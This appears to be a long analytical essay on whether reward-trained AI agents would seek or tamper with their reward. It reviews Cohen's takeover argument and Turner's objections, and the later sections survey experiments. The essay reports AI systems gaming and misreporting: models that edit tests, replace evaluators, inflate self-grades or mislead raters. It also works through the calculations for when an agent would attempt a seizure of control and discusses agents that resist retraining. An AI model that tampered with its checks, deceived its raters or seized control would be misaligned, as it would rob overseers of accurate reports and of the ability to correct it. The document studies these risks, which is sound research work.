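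Embeddedness thus removes the guarantees that come with AIXI, but it doesn't remove the motive to tamper.

### When people can still switch the agent off

A host of the podcast Hear This Idea asks whether a somewhat advanced agent might do catastrophic harm without taking over the world. Cohen doubts that his argument would apply, because visible tampering would get the agent shut down, making it a poor way to collect long-term reward.

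Elsewhere he argues more specifically that to kill everyone, an agent would have to survive people's attempts to destroy it, including with conventional weapons, and would therefore need control of strategically important infrastructure. So he doesn't expect merely human-level AI to pose an existential danger on its own. It could still do a good deal of lesser harm, as when a human-level shop agent empties the owner's bank account.

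Cohen's claim also assumes that a weak agent knows it is weak. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans for seizing control, each with a true 10% chance of success, and wrongly rates ten of them at 80%. It will choose one of those ten, and it will probably fail. *Embedded Agency* calls this effect the optimizer's curse: the option with the highest estimate is likely to be one that the agent has overrated. A real agent may not correct for this as an ideal Bayesian would. We should therefore expect some weak agents to make attempts that will probably fail, which would at least warn their owners.

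### When does an attempt pay?

The following two calculations are simple illustrations with invented numbers, and neither comes from Cohen.

The first extends the earlier shop example, in which an agent that earned 7 out of 10 needed a better than 70% chance of seizing the signal. In general, if success brings 1 per evening for the N evenings the agent counts, failure ends all reward and honest work brings r̄ per evening, an attempt with success chance p pays when

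p > r̄.

An agent that gets a reward of 0.9 from honest work should wait to seize control of its reward until its chance of success is above 90%, while one that gets 0.2 should act as soon as its chance passes 20%. The agent with the lower reward is therefore dangerous at a lower level of ability, but it is also more likely to fail and be noticed. If agents act at a 25% chance, three out of four first attempts will fail where people can see them, compared with one in 20 if they wait for 95%.

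An agent may have reason to wait even longer if its chances of success are improving. With r̄ = 0.6 and N = 10,000, an attempt now with a 70% chance of success is worth 7,000, which beats the 6,000 from honest work. But if another 1,000 evenings of honest work would raise the chance to 95%, waiting is worth 600 + 0.95 × 9,000 = 9,150.

By contrast, an agent whose owner plans to replace it tomorrow has no rewards from honest work to lose, so any chance of success justifies an attempt. Cohen's threshold therefore depends on the rewards the agent expects from honest work as well as on its ability.

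Now suppose the agent tampers without protecting itself. The tampering brings 1 per evening, goes unnoticed for d evenings and then ends all reward. If the agent has to choose between tampering now and never tampering, tampering pays when

d > r̄ · N.

| Evenings the agent counts (N) | Evenings that tampering must go unnoticed, if r̄ = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3 |
| 50 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 |

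If the owner takes 40 evenings to notice tampering, an agent that considers only its next 50 evenings of reward should tamper, and one that considers its next 10,000 should not. Short-sighted agents may therefore tamper early and on a small scale, while far-sighted ones may do nothing suspicious until they can succeed.

### Is small tampering an early sign of something worse?

In theory, an agent that overwrites tonight's score and one that secures a power station can have the same motive but differ in how far ahead they look and what they are able to do. If developers gave the short-sighted agent a longer horizon and changed nothing else, it would stop tampering visibly, and its owner might wrongly conclude that the problem was fixed. If the argument is right, we should therefore expect less small tampering as agents become more far-sighted, but we would also expect this if developers had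 got better at training honest agents.

Seizing power also requires abilities that overwriting a number doesn't, such as concealment and planning against opposition. A short-sighted agent that tampers has shown that it can find the memory cell and is willing to change it, but not that it would carry out a years-long campaign. Training might simply have made tampering a habit, without the agent predicting reward at all. In that case, its tampering would not be a precursor of the takeover that Cohen describes.

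What we can learn from an agent's restraint depends on which kinds of agent we think it might be. Suppose we think it is equally likely to be indifferent to reward, a short-sighted reward maximizer or a far-sighted one. We give it three chances to tamper with its reward in ways that the owner will notice a month later. A short-sighted maximizer would take each chance 90% of the time, and the other two kinds of agent never would. If the agent refuses all three, the probability that it is a short-sighted maximizer falls from a third to about 0.05%. The other two possibilities rise equally, to almost 50% each, so its restraint hasn't helped us distinguish an indifferent agent from a far-sighted maximizer.

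*Embedded Agency* reaches a similar view from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. The survey describes four ways this can happen and suggests that they tend to appear one after another as optimization increases. Deliberate manipulation of the measure comes last, and weak systems show little sign of it, partly because a manipulator has reason to wait until testing is over. The suggested order is based on theory rather than experiments.

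### Could present evidence count against the argument?

A natural objection is that nothing a weak agent does could count against such an argument. Tampering looks like an early warning, but an agent that doesn't tamper may be waiting for a better opportunity. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) accept something close to this for the most capable agents. They write that tests of sufficiently capable long-term planners are "unlikely to uncover these dangerous tendencies", and propose that developers not be allowed to build such agents. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025), a position paper, adds that testing for existential risks in real environments is itself dangerous.

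The complaint is fair about the good behavior of today's agents. If the argument predicts that behavior, nobody can also cite it as support for the argument. But the conclusion depends on assumptions that researchers can test one at a time, mostly on agents too weak to be dangerous. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says his argument moves uncertainty about the future into its assumptions. The tests below are suggestions, not established procedures.

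| Assumption | A possible test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people | Give agents and people unfamiliar games in which a fault in the scoring program also affects the score | Agents that play as well as people never consider the scoring program |
| 2. It plans rationally what to learn | Offer clues about what earns points, at different prices | Capable agents ignore clues worth far more than they cost |
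| 3. It has no large bias towards the distal model | Let accidents separate the task from the score while rewards continue | Agents keep trusting the task after many contrary rewards |
| 4. A test that separates the models is cheap | Ask experts to find such a test using only the agent's permitted actions | A proof that every such test is costly |
| 5. A takeover is possible | In a sealed copy of a computer network, see whether agents can disable controls and keep themselves running | Some necessary step stays impossible however capable the agent |
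| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent wins if winning is possible | Stage simulated contests over resources between agents of very different ability | The weaker side keeps winning about as often, however large the gap |

The third test could also measure the bias. Suppose that each contrary reward is an accident with probability 1/8 under the distal model, and certain under the proximal model. Each such reward then moves the agent 3 bits towards the proximal model, so an agent that switches after four of them started with a bias of about 12 bits. That is roughly the largest bias at which the earlier agent with 10,000 rewards ahead of it would still have run the experiment.

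The fifth assumption is much harder to test, because success in a sealed network would show only that some parts of a takeover are possible. If experts failed to find a test of the fourth assumption that uses few resources, that would also settle little, since a more capable agent might find one they had missed.

Researchers could also test whether a particular agent is a reward maximizer. In a sealed simulation, they could tell it the probability p of getting away with tampering, and vary both p and the reward for honest work, r̄. A reward maximizer that understands the odds should start tampering when p rises above r̄. If the agent still refuses when tampering is certain to succeed and has no downside, it is probably not a reward maximizer, unless it suspects a test and expects punishment afterwards.

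*Embedded Agency* discusses getting around such suspicion by repeatedly simulating the end of training, so that the agent can't tell when its real deployment has begun. It argues that this probably wouldn't be enough, because good average behavior in the simulations could hide a single failure, and a capable agent could save that failure for when it would do the most damage.

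## Does training with rewards produce a system that pursues reward?

Theorists gave the agents discussed so far the goal of maximizing reward, but developers can't write a goal into a neural network this way. They train the network with rewards until it scores well, often without knowing why it does. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that such a network will probably not make reward its main goal.

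The dispute that followed has conflated several questions. Is reward a trained system's goal by definition? If not, does training tend to make it the goal? And would the system treat people any differently if it sought reward only as a means to something else?

### How a reward changes a network

Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient training. The network gives each available action a probability, and the agent picks an action at random in those proportions. Once the reward is known, a training program changes the network's weights, θ, by

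Δθ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action a in the situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and α sets the size of the steps.

Suppose the shop agent's network has a single weight, θ, and chooses between restocking the shelves and cutting prices. It restocks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. Let α be 0.5 and the owner's average score be 6. The agent restocks, and the owner types her score.

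| Score | R − b | New θ | Chance of restocking next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −4 | −1.0 | 27% |

The training program uses the score only as a multiplier in its calculation. The network doesn't have to receive, predict or represent the score.

An action the agent never takes has no effect on the weights. Suppose the two options are now honest work, which scores 6 on average, and overwriting the stored number, which scores 10. The network starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing to overwrite. The first overwrite would multiply the odds of another by about 7, and ten overwrites would bring the chance to roughly 30%. But reaching ten would take about 1.2 billion evenings, or more than three million years, most of them spent waiting for the first overwrite.

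An agent that plans with a learned model of reward can overwrite its score on the first evening, without ever having done so before. If its model implies that tonight's score will equal whatever number is in memory, the agent predicts a 10 for overwriting that number and a 6 for honest work. AIXI and the agent in Cohen's argument both plan this way.

### Turner's case against reward as the goal

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and get no reward. The definition concerns only what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it out of habit, and a reward maximizer that plans would meet it too, at least when it expected no punishment for its choice.

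Turner uses the example of eating pizza to explain why he doesn't expect training to produce agents that pursue reward. When somebody eats a slice with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, which might be that the shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun. A thought about reward gets stronger only if the person was already having it, for instance by thinking how rewarding the pizza would be. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it reinforces whatever the agent was doing or thinking at the time.

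Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is paying attention to the trash at the time, so the training strengthens its habits of finding trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button changes its habits. Turner asks why it would then seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made that outcome attractive.

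Turner adds that a robot that wants trash put away would have a reason to leave its reward button alone. It can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of putting trash away. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. An agent that pressed the button by accident early in training might learn to keep pressing it, so he would keep the button out of reach until the agent could foresee the effects.

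This defence works only for an agent that understands its own training and cares about the distant future. Turner's comparison with people also supports him less than it first appears to. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Although he doesn't think pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal, and he expects capable agents to have some weaker desires for reward, his guess implies that most people would fail a version of his own test.

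Turner also answers a common argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want reward. He replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly don't pursue that. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching goals and for reaching red objects.

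The other argument is that certain RL algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, spreads the value of a reward backwards through the states that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 twenty steps away adds about 12 to the current state's value. Turner points out that if drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, the algorithm would eventually send you there to take them. But the theorems assume an agent that tries everything, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself.

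These replies show that a reward signal doesn't become a goal by definition, but not that it rarely becomes one. Turner also limited his claim in a 2023 note, which restricts the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods. These methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used refinement PPO, adjust the policy directly without planning through a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI would kill people and wirehead forever, unless its reward were something like a constant, but he doubts that AIXI is the limit of any real training method.

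### Breeding dogs or feeding them biscuits

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* restates part of Turner's case. People often explain RL by describing a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Ringer thinks RL is more like asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually you have dogs that sit on command, even though none of them has ever had a biscuit.

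Ringer applies this to an experiment much like Cohen's star example, with a coin in place of the star. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, and it kept going right after they moved the coin to the left. Training had also selected for going right, which can explain behavior that would be puzzling if the agent wanted the coin.

In a common story about deception, a model wants reward, notices that it can deceive the people who rate it, and does so. With the change of wording, Ringer also replaces this story with two possibilities. Raters may approve of deceptive behavior without realizing that it is deceptive, and training then strengthens the behavior even if the model has no goal. Or training may produce a model whose own goal correlates with high ratings, and the model may deceive people to pursue that goal.

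Ringer goes too far in saying that a learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward" because the model never sees the reward. A student who never sees her exam results can still work for high marks if she knows that examiners award them. Designers can also give a network its reward as an input, as a commenter on the essay points out.

Another comment on *Models Don't "Get Reward"* questions whether selection would find a reward optimizer. Training changes a network in small steps, so if all the networks close to a reward optimizer score badly, training may have no path to it, however well the optimizer itself would score.

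### Cohen's reply

In the Hear This Idea interview, the hosts raised Turner's and Ringer's objections with Cohen. He replied with his example of the unfamiliar video games. He argued that an agent that masters them must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and he uses "reward" to mean that observation.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about words. Turner uses "reward" to mean the number that the training program uses. Cohen explains in a forum comment that his agent isn't sure from the start that its past rewards "are" the physical signals. Cohen would describe the robot that Turner says wants trash put away as believing that reward comes from putting trash away.

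But Cohen and Turner disagree about what the robot would do on discovering that covering a camera also gets the button pressed. Cohen expects a capable robot with a long horizon to try this just in case, provided it takes little effort and the robot doesn't have an enormous bias towards trash. Turner's robot has no reason to try it. If it covered the camera by accident, training would make it somewhat more likely to do so again, but it wouldn't conclude that it had been wrong about its goal.

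Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that keep receiving feedback while they work and have to learn from it. A network with fixed weights may instead get its goal from a written instruction. Somebody could falsify that instruction too, since it is also an observation, but the network doesn't need to keep receiving scores to act on it.

He also questions whether a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to, and would want tremendous evidence before believing it. This is easier to believe for a single task, since an agent rewarded for putting trash away can get full reward if that is all it wants, than for a system that has to do thousands of tasks. Turner grants that if an agent solves mazes and writes sonnets, training may strengthen thoughts about reward in both tasks, while it strengthens each task's own habits only in that task.

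Cohen answers that evolution is slow and is still changing humans. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have shaped how people respond to them. An RL algorithm, by contrast, could use a learned model of the world to train a policy on situations that have never happened.

The rarity of the shop agent's overwrites offers less protection if its developers train it in a simulation that includes the computer's memory, because 1.2 billion evenings may then take days instead of millions of years. The agent could learn to overwrite its score without ever having done so in the shop. But the simulation would have to represent the memory and the reward accurately, and developers could leave both out.

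### Planning systems

The writer gwern objects that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of algorithms and that many others do optimize reward, including AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and uses a neural network to estimate how good each position is. With enough search, it would reach the end of every game, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer affect its choice of move. Gwern therefore regards the network as a store of shortcuts for a search that maximizes reward.

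He points out that when such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, because their reward doesn't depend on the margin. An agent that had learned to pursue captures for their own sake wouldn't do this.

Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its competence comes from searching directly for reward. He doesn't think this describes AlphaZero, whose search depends heavily on a learned estimate. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking 40 moves ahead would mean examining about 10⁵⁹ continuations, so real searches rarely get near the end of the game. But the sacrificed-pieces example supports gwern's view, since the program gives up a proxy when the proxy stops helping it win.

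Even if gwern is right about AlphaZero, the program has no reason to tamper with its score because its model, like that of Cohen's chess program, contains only the game.

Gwern argues more broadly that simple training can produce a planner. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced people, who do. A policy-gradient method might likewise produce a network that models the world and searches that model for ways to get reward. Turner limits his claim to model-free methods, but that term describes the training algorithm and leaves open what kind of network it produces.

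### Models that understand their training

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how training with rewards might produce a system that pursues reward. She imagines a company training a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, mostly with human ratings. Alex needs to understand people and machine learning to do its work, so it comes to understand how people train and rate it, which Cotra calls situational awareness.

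Alex's raters are sometimes wrong, and Alex then gets a better rating for agreeing with them than for correcting them. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Cotra writes, Alex would have scored better by keeping quiet about the Earth's motion. She expects training to push Alex towards "playing the training game", which means looking as good as possible to its raters and disregarding what they want whenever that scores better.

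Suppose an honest model averages 7 out of 10, and deception would add 2 points in one task out of 50. A model that played the training game would average 7.04. The difference is small, but it always favors the second model. More careful raters would make such tasks rarer, but even eliminating them would only make the two models score equally. Cotra thinks it would be reckless to rely on training being powerful enough to produce Alex but too weak to find the higher-scoring strategy.

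After reading Turner, Ringer stopped regarding the training game as a certainty. He came to think it could happen only once training had somehow made the model pursue goals. That is a fair correction to the strongest version of the claim, but Cotra says much the same. By "incentivized" she means that playing the game would earn more reward than other behavior, and she treats whether training would find it as a separate question. She concludes that a takeover is more likely than not only on the assumptions that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and that the companies take only basic precautions.

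### What Turner changed his mind about

In 2022 Turner argued that an agent's thoughts about reward would come too late to matter. Early in training, the agent wouldn't know about reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. The agent would come to value other things first, as people value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system.

He retracted this in 2025. In a later essay on TurnTrout, he explains that he hadn't understood how much language models know before RL begins. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, including discussions of rewards and AI systems that seek them. A model can therefore start RL already able to think about reward. By Turner's reasoning, training can strengthen such thoughts if they lead to high scores.

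This is one reason he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He also worries that a model may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward, see itself as a smart AI, and behave accordingly. He now thinks developers can shape a language model's priorities quite easily, so they could probably make one that puts reward first if they wanted to.

Turner still maintains that the definition of reward doesn't make it a system's goal and that realistic reward functions don't represent goals. He still predicts that RL won't spontaneously produce a system whose main aim is its reward signal. Critics have cited how often language models engage in "reward hacking" as evidence against him. He replies that nearly all of it is specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He also cites *Sycophancy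 to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which a model rarely altered its own reward function when it could.

The reply is partly right. A model that fakes its test answers has found an unintended way to pass, which it might do out of habit. But a reward maximizer would fake them too, so specification gaming doesn't support Turner's view either. He acknowledges that researchers have no reliable way to tell why a model chose an action. Even if the model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may mean only that it wants to do well, it may be repeating a phrase common in its training text, or it may want reward as a means to something else.

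### Reward as a means

An agent that doesn't care about reward may still want to control it. In a footnote to the 2022 essay, Turner quotes Quintin Pope as saying that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

Either motive could lead an agent to take control of the shop owner's keyboard, but the training equation shows how its actions could then differ. A reward maximizer would type a 10 every evening. An agent that only wanted to keep its present goals would do better to type the current average, 6, because R − b would then be 0 and its weights wouldn't change. It could also cut the cable.

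Cotra similarly expects Alex to seek control even if it doesn't care about reward, because it can pursue its other aims more freely once people can no longer retrain it. Even an Alex that started out wanting to help people would have had to play the training game to keep scoring well, so we could learn little from its behavior in training about which aims it had kept.

Turner's essay answers the claim that an agent will seize its reward because it wants reward. It doesn't offer general reassurance, because an agent might resist correction for another reason. But the claim that it will resist also needs support, since the agent would need aims that extend beyond its current task and conflict with what people would do to it. An agent that only wants today's trash put away, for example, has little reason to resist being retrained tomorrow.

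A system's motive for seeking reward would matter in other situations too. If developers stopped giving rewards, a system that had sought them only to get through training would have no reason to keep seeking them. Promising a high score might persuade a system that wanted reward for its own sake to cooperate, but it would not satisfy one that wanted reward only to protect some other aim.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares how likely training is to produce fitness-seekers and schemers. A fitness-seeker wants to do well by the standards that training selects for, such as reward. A schemer tries to meet the same standards, but only to protect a long-term goal. Training might favour either over a collection of separate habits, because each has a single goal that applies in every task. But the schemer also has to keep checking whether good performance still serves its long-term goal.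 If it always does during training, the check never changes the schemer's behaviour and might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is a plausible guess about how networks lose computation they don't need, and it would make reward a likelier final goal than Turner expects.

### What would count as evidence

Turner has published exact conditions for deciding whether he was wrong. His first prediction concerns whether anyone will show, in a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication, that an RL-trained system does all of the following:

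- When it has a clear choice, it takes more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in diverse kinds of task.
- It does so because of standard RL training, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of reward maximization.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

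The second prediction is about whether RL alone was responsible. For the answer to be yes, the answer to the first must also be yes. Researchers must also either get the same behavior from a model that was never trained on text about AI, show that the behavior persists after they reliably remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or credibly trace the behavior to RL and rule out imitation.

A system could therefore match the first prediction but not the second. It would be a reward optimizer, but perhaps only because it had learned from text that AIs optimize reward. The reason would matter to the shop owner mainly when she chose how to train the next agent.

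Testing the 70% threshold requires many trials. A system that took the reward in 15 of 20 choices would have an observed rate of 75%, but a system with a true rate of 60% would take it at least that often about one time in eight. The third condition is more restrictive because it excludes a system that cares only about reward but has no chance to tamper. It would also miss a far-sighted system that waits because it expects people to notice tampering. A negative result would therefore be much less informative than a positive one.

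Nobody else in the dispute has set out conditions this precise. The other rows of the table are inferences from what each person has argued.

| | Would support the view | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | Systems that could easily raise their reward without doing the task mostly don't | A published result that meets his conditions |
| Cohen | Broadly capable agents test what their rewards depend on whenever a test is cheap | Agents master unfamiliar tasks but never question the designers' version of the goal |
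| Gwern | Systems that plan more give up learned proxies more readily when the proxies stop bringing reward | Systems that plan well keep pursuing the proxies at the cost of reward |
| Cotra | Models that understand their training mislead raters where this scores better | Such models stay honest through long training in which dishonesty reliably scores better |

Cotra doubts that observations will soon lead the two sides to agree, since a model that has stopped misbehaving is consistent with both views. Giving a model a real chance to take over would settle the question, but she points out that nobody can safely run that test.

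## What have trained models done when they could alter their own reward?

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), small RL agents learned to tamper with their own observations. The agent in one simulated garden waters tomato plants by walking over them and receives reward for each one that looks watered. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The agent can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the tomatoes look watered, much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The researchers kept a hidden count of the plants that really had water. They trained two standard RL programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps from each of 20 random starting points, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both programs learned to earn high reward by altering what they saw while the plants dried out. But they had found the bucket by moving at random, and had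 no way to tell it apart from what Leike and colleagues describe as an ingenious way of turning on a sprinkler.

A language model can know the difference, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has adapted the garden for them. If the argument applies to language models, we would expect them to know how their reward is produced, be willing to alter that process, prefer reward to the task, and protect any control they gain. Researchers have found a lot of evidence about whether models have this knowledge and are willing to use it, less about whether they prefer reward to the task, and very little about whether they protect their control.

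### What models know about their graders

In training, a program called a grader usually scores a model's work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how models view their graders. They used saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that included no safety training and was meant to make the model more capable.

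In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that a grader would reward even ones. A checkpoint from late in training identified the conflict and disregarded the user's request. In another test, a model found the grader's script in its workspace and added an irrelevant piece of code because the script checked for it. The researchers chose these examples for their clarity, but the behavior wasn't rare on tests they designed to elicit it, where checkpoints looked for the grader in up to a third of samples.

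Models can also represent a grader internally without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell, so those representations had apparently been helping it score better.

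These findings support Cohen's first assumption, that a capable agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from. The argument would have been much weaker if models that understood software had never reasoned about the software that scored them.

### Altering a score that counts

When a model can set its own reward, training soon teaches it to do so. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news articles. The experiment compared three arrangements:

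- **Control:** the reward was the accuracy of the answer.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade was the reward.

The honest and selfgrade models received the same prompts, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting the grade determine the reward.

On summarization, Llama's reward under selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 under selfgrade and by about 0.55 under the honest arrangement, where a high grade earned nothing. So only about 0.37 of the selfgrade gap can come from control over the reward, and the rest is ordinary overconfidence. Grades rose much less on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

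The result follows from the policy-gradient equation. High grades earned high reward, so training made them more likely, and nothing in the reward encouraged good summaries. The models never had to choose between doing the task and getting the reward, because they could have written an excellent summary and still given it a 1. Mistral did something similar in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether models will corrupt a score that the designers asked them to supply, not about whether they prefer reward to doing the task.

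Other models have learned to tamper with scoring programs. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model that can edit the code that tests its solutions and replaces the real checks with print statements that always pass. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to write code and rewarded any solution that passed its tests. Both models learned to edit the test files.

### From milder gaming to the reward function

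In all of those cases, training rewarded the tampering directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would tamper if training had rewarded only other kinds of gaming. They trained language models on a curriculum of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then gave the models access to their own reward function, which no earlier environment had trained them to rewrite.

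Some trained models have rewritten their own reward when they could. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that this happened in fewer than 1% of trials and calls the result striking because nobody had trained the models to do it. Denison and colleagues tried retraining models not to game their reward and, separately, training them to be harmless, but neither eliminated the tampering.

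This is evidence that the models were willing to edit the file, which goes beyond the behavior that training had rewarded. But the low rate of editing counts against these models being reward maximizers. An agent that understood the file, wanted reward and expected no punishment should have edited it nearly every time. The models also had nothing to gain, since the files they edited played no part in their actual training, as *Alignment Tampering* (2026) notes. The review adds that ordinary training may never resemble the curriculum.

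A low rate would be less reassuring if the edits did count. The shop agent from the earlier training example started with a one-in-a-billion chance of overwriting its score and needed more than three million years to make a habit of it. If it started at one in a thousand instead, perhaps because it had learned to game other things, then with the same training equation and scores it would first overwrite its score after about 1,000 evenings, again about 140 evenings later, and a third time about 20 evenings after that. Its chance of doing so again would then be about 26%. This would take a little over three years, or far less in a simulation.

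### Cheating on METR's tests

METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, has seen models alter scoring code even though it gave them no special training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on o3, which METR tested before the model's release. When asked to write a program that solved coding-contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success. On another task, it redefined "equal" so that any answer matched the correct one.

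METR counted the runs in which it found cheating on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and HCAST, a broader set that includes a lot of software work.

| Task | Runs with cheating | What o3 typically did | Gaming or tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a training script (RE-Bench) | 21 of 21 | Prepared the answer in advance so that the script looked fast | Gaming |
| Build a system for coding contests (RE-Bench) | 12 of 28 | Replaced the evaluator or searched for leaked solutions | Both |
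| Speed up a small GPU program (RE-Bench) | 6 of 24 | Overwrote the grader's timer or copied its answer | Both |
| All RE-Bench tasks | 39 of 128 (30%) | | |
| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) | | |

The last column separates gaming from tampering, a distinction used throughout the argument but one METR didn't make in its count. On the task where o3 cheated every time, it was gaming, because the scoring program still worked as written. There are fewer cases of real tampering, but they are hard to reconcile with Turner's view that nearly everything people call reward hacking is specification gaming.

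METR thinks cheating was so much more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. METR may also have missed many cases, since it relied on unusually high scores and another model to pick out runs for people to check. In a few cases, it wasn't clear whether the behavior counted as cheating. On the coding-contest task, for example, o3 often tried to read answers that it wrongly thought were in its files, and METR decided to treat this as cheating.

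o3 often knew that it was doing something unwanted. After it produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably said yes. METR also changed the prompt for the training-script task and ran each version 20 times. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, and still in 80% when the prompt asked it not to. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended, and 70% when METR told it that the work would help Alzheimer's research. With so few runs, the differences between these figures could easily be chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating.

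In a small one-week replication that BlueDot published, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a similar task, and clearer instructions made no difference. When the prompt warned that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten. A reward maximizer would respond this way because the penalty lowers the reward it can expect from cheating, but so would a model that took the warning as a sign that the rule was serious. A language model judged which runs involved cheating, so the counts are a little uncertain.

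It is also hard to call any of this reward tampering because, as METR points out, models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. o3 therefore earned no reward by replacing the evaluator. METR's explanation is that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the behavior over to similar tasks. It may have cheated out of habit, or it may have been seeking reward and mistakenly expected cheating to earn it. People who attempt the same tasks for METR can earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way, although people also have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

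By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to make one measurement of a model's ability unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

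| How METR scores runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. A run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, and excluding such runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks. In the examples METR describes, GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to get information. It hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests, and on another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. This is good evidence that the model looked for ways around the scoring, but weaker evidence that it would rewrite the scoring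 itself.

### Why written reasoning doesn't settle the motive

The thoughts that reasoning models write out before they act are quite good evidence of what the models are doing, but poorer evidence of why they cheat. METR compared some of o3's private reasoning with its public explanations and found that both described the same tricks.

Turner's point about the phrase "to get higher reward" also applies here. If a model writes that it will edit a test "so the grader passes this", it may want the reward, or it may think the user asked it to make the tests pass.

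A model's actions can also depend on a grader that its reasoning never mentions. In the tests of o3's checkpoints, the models discussed graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any discussion of graders. Højmark and colleagues found that even when a model does discuss the grader, its reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to what it finally does.

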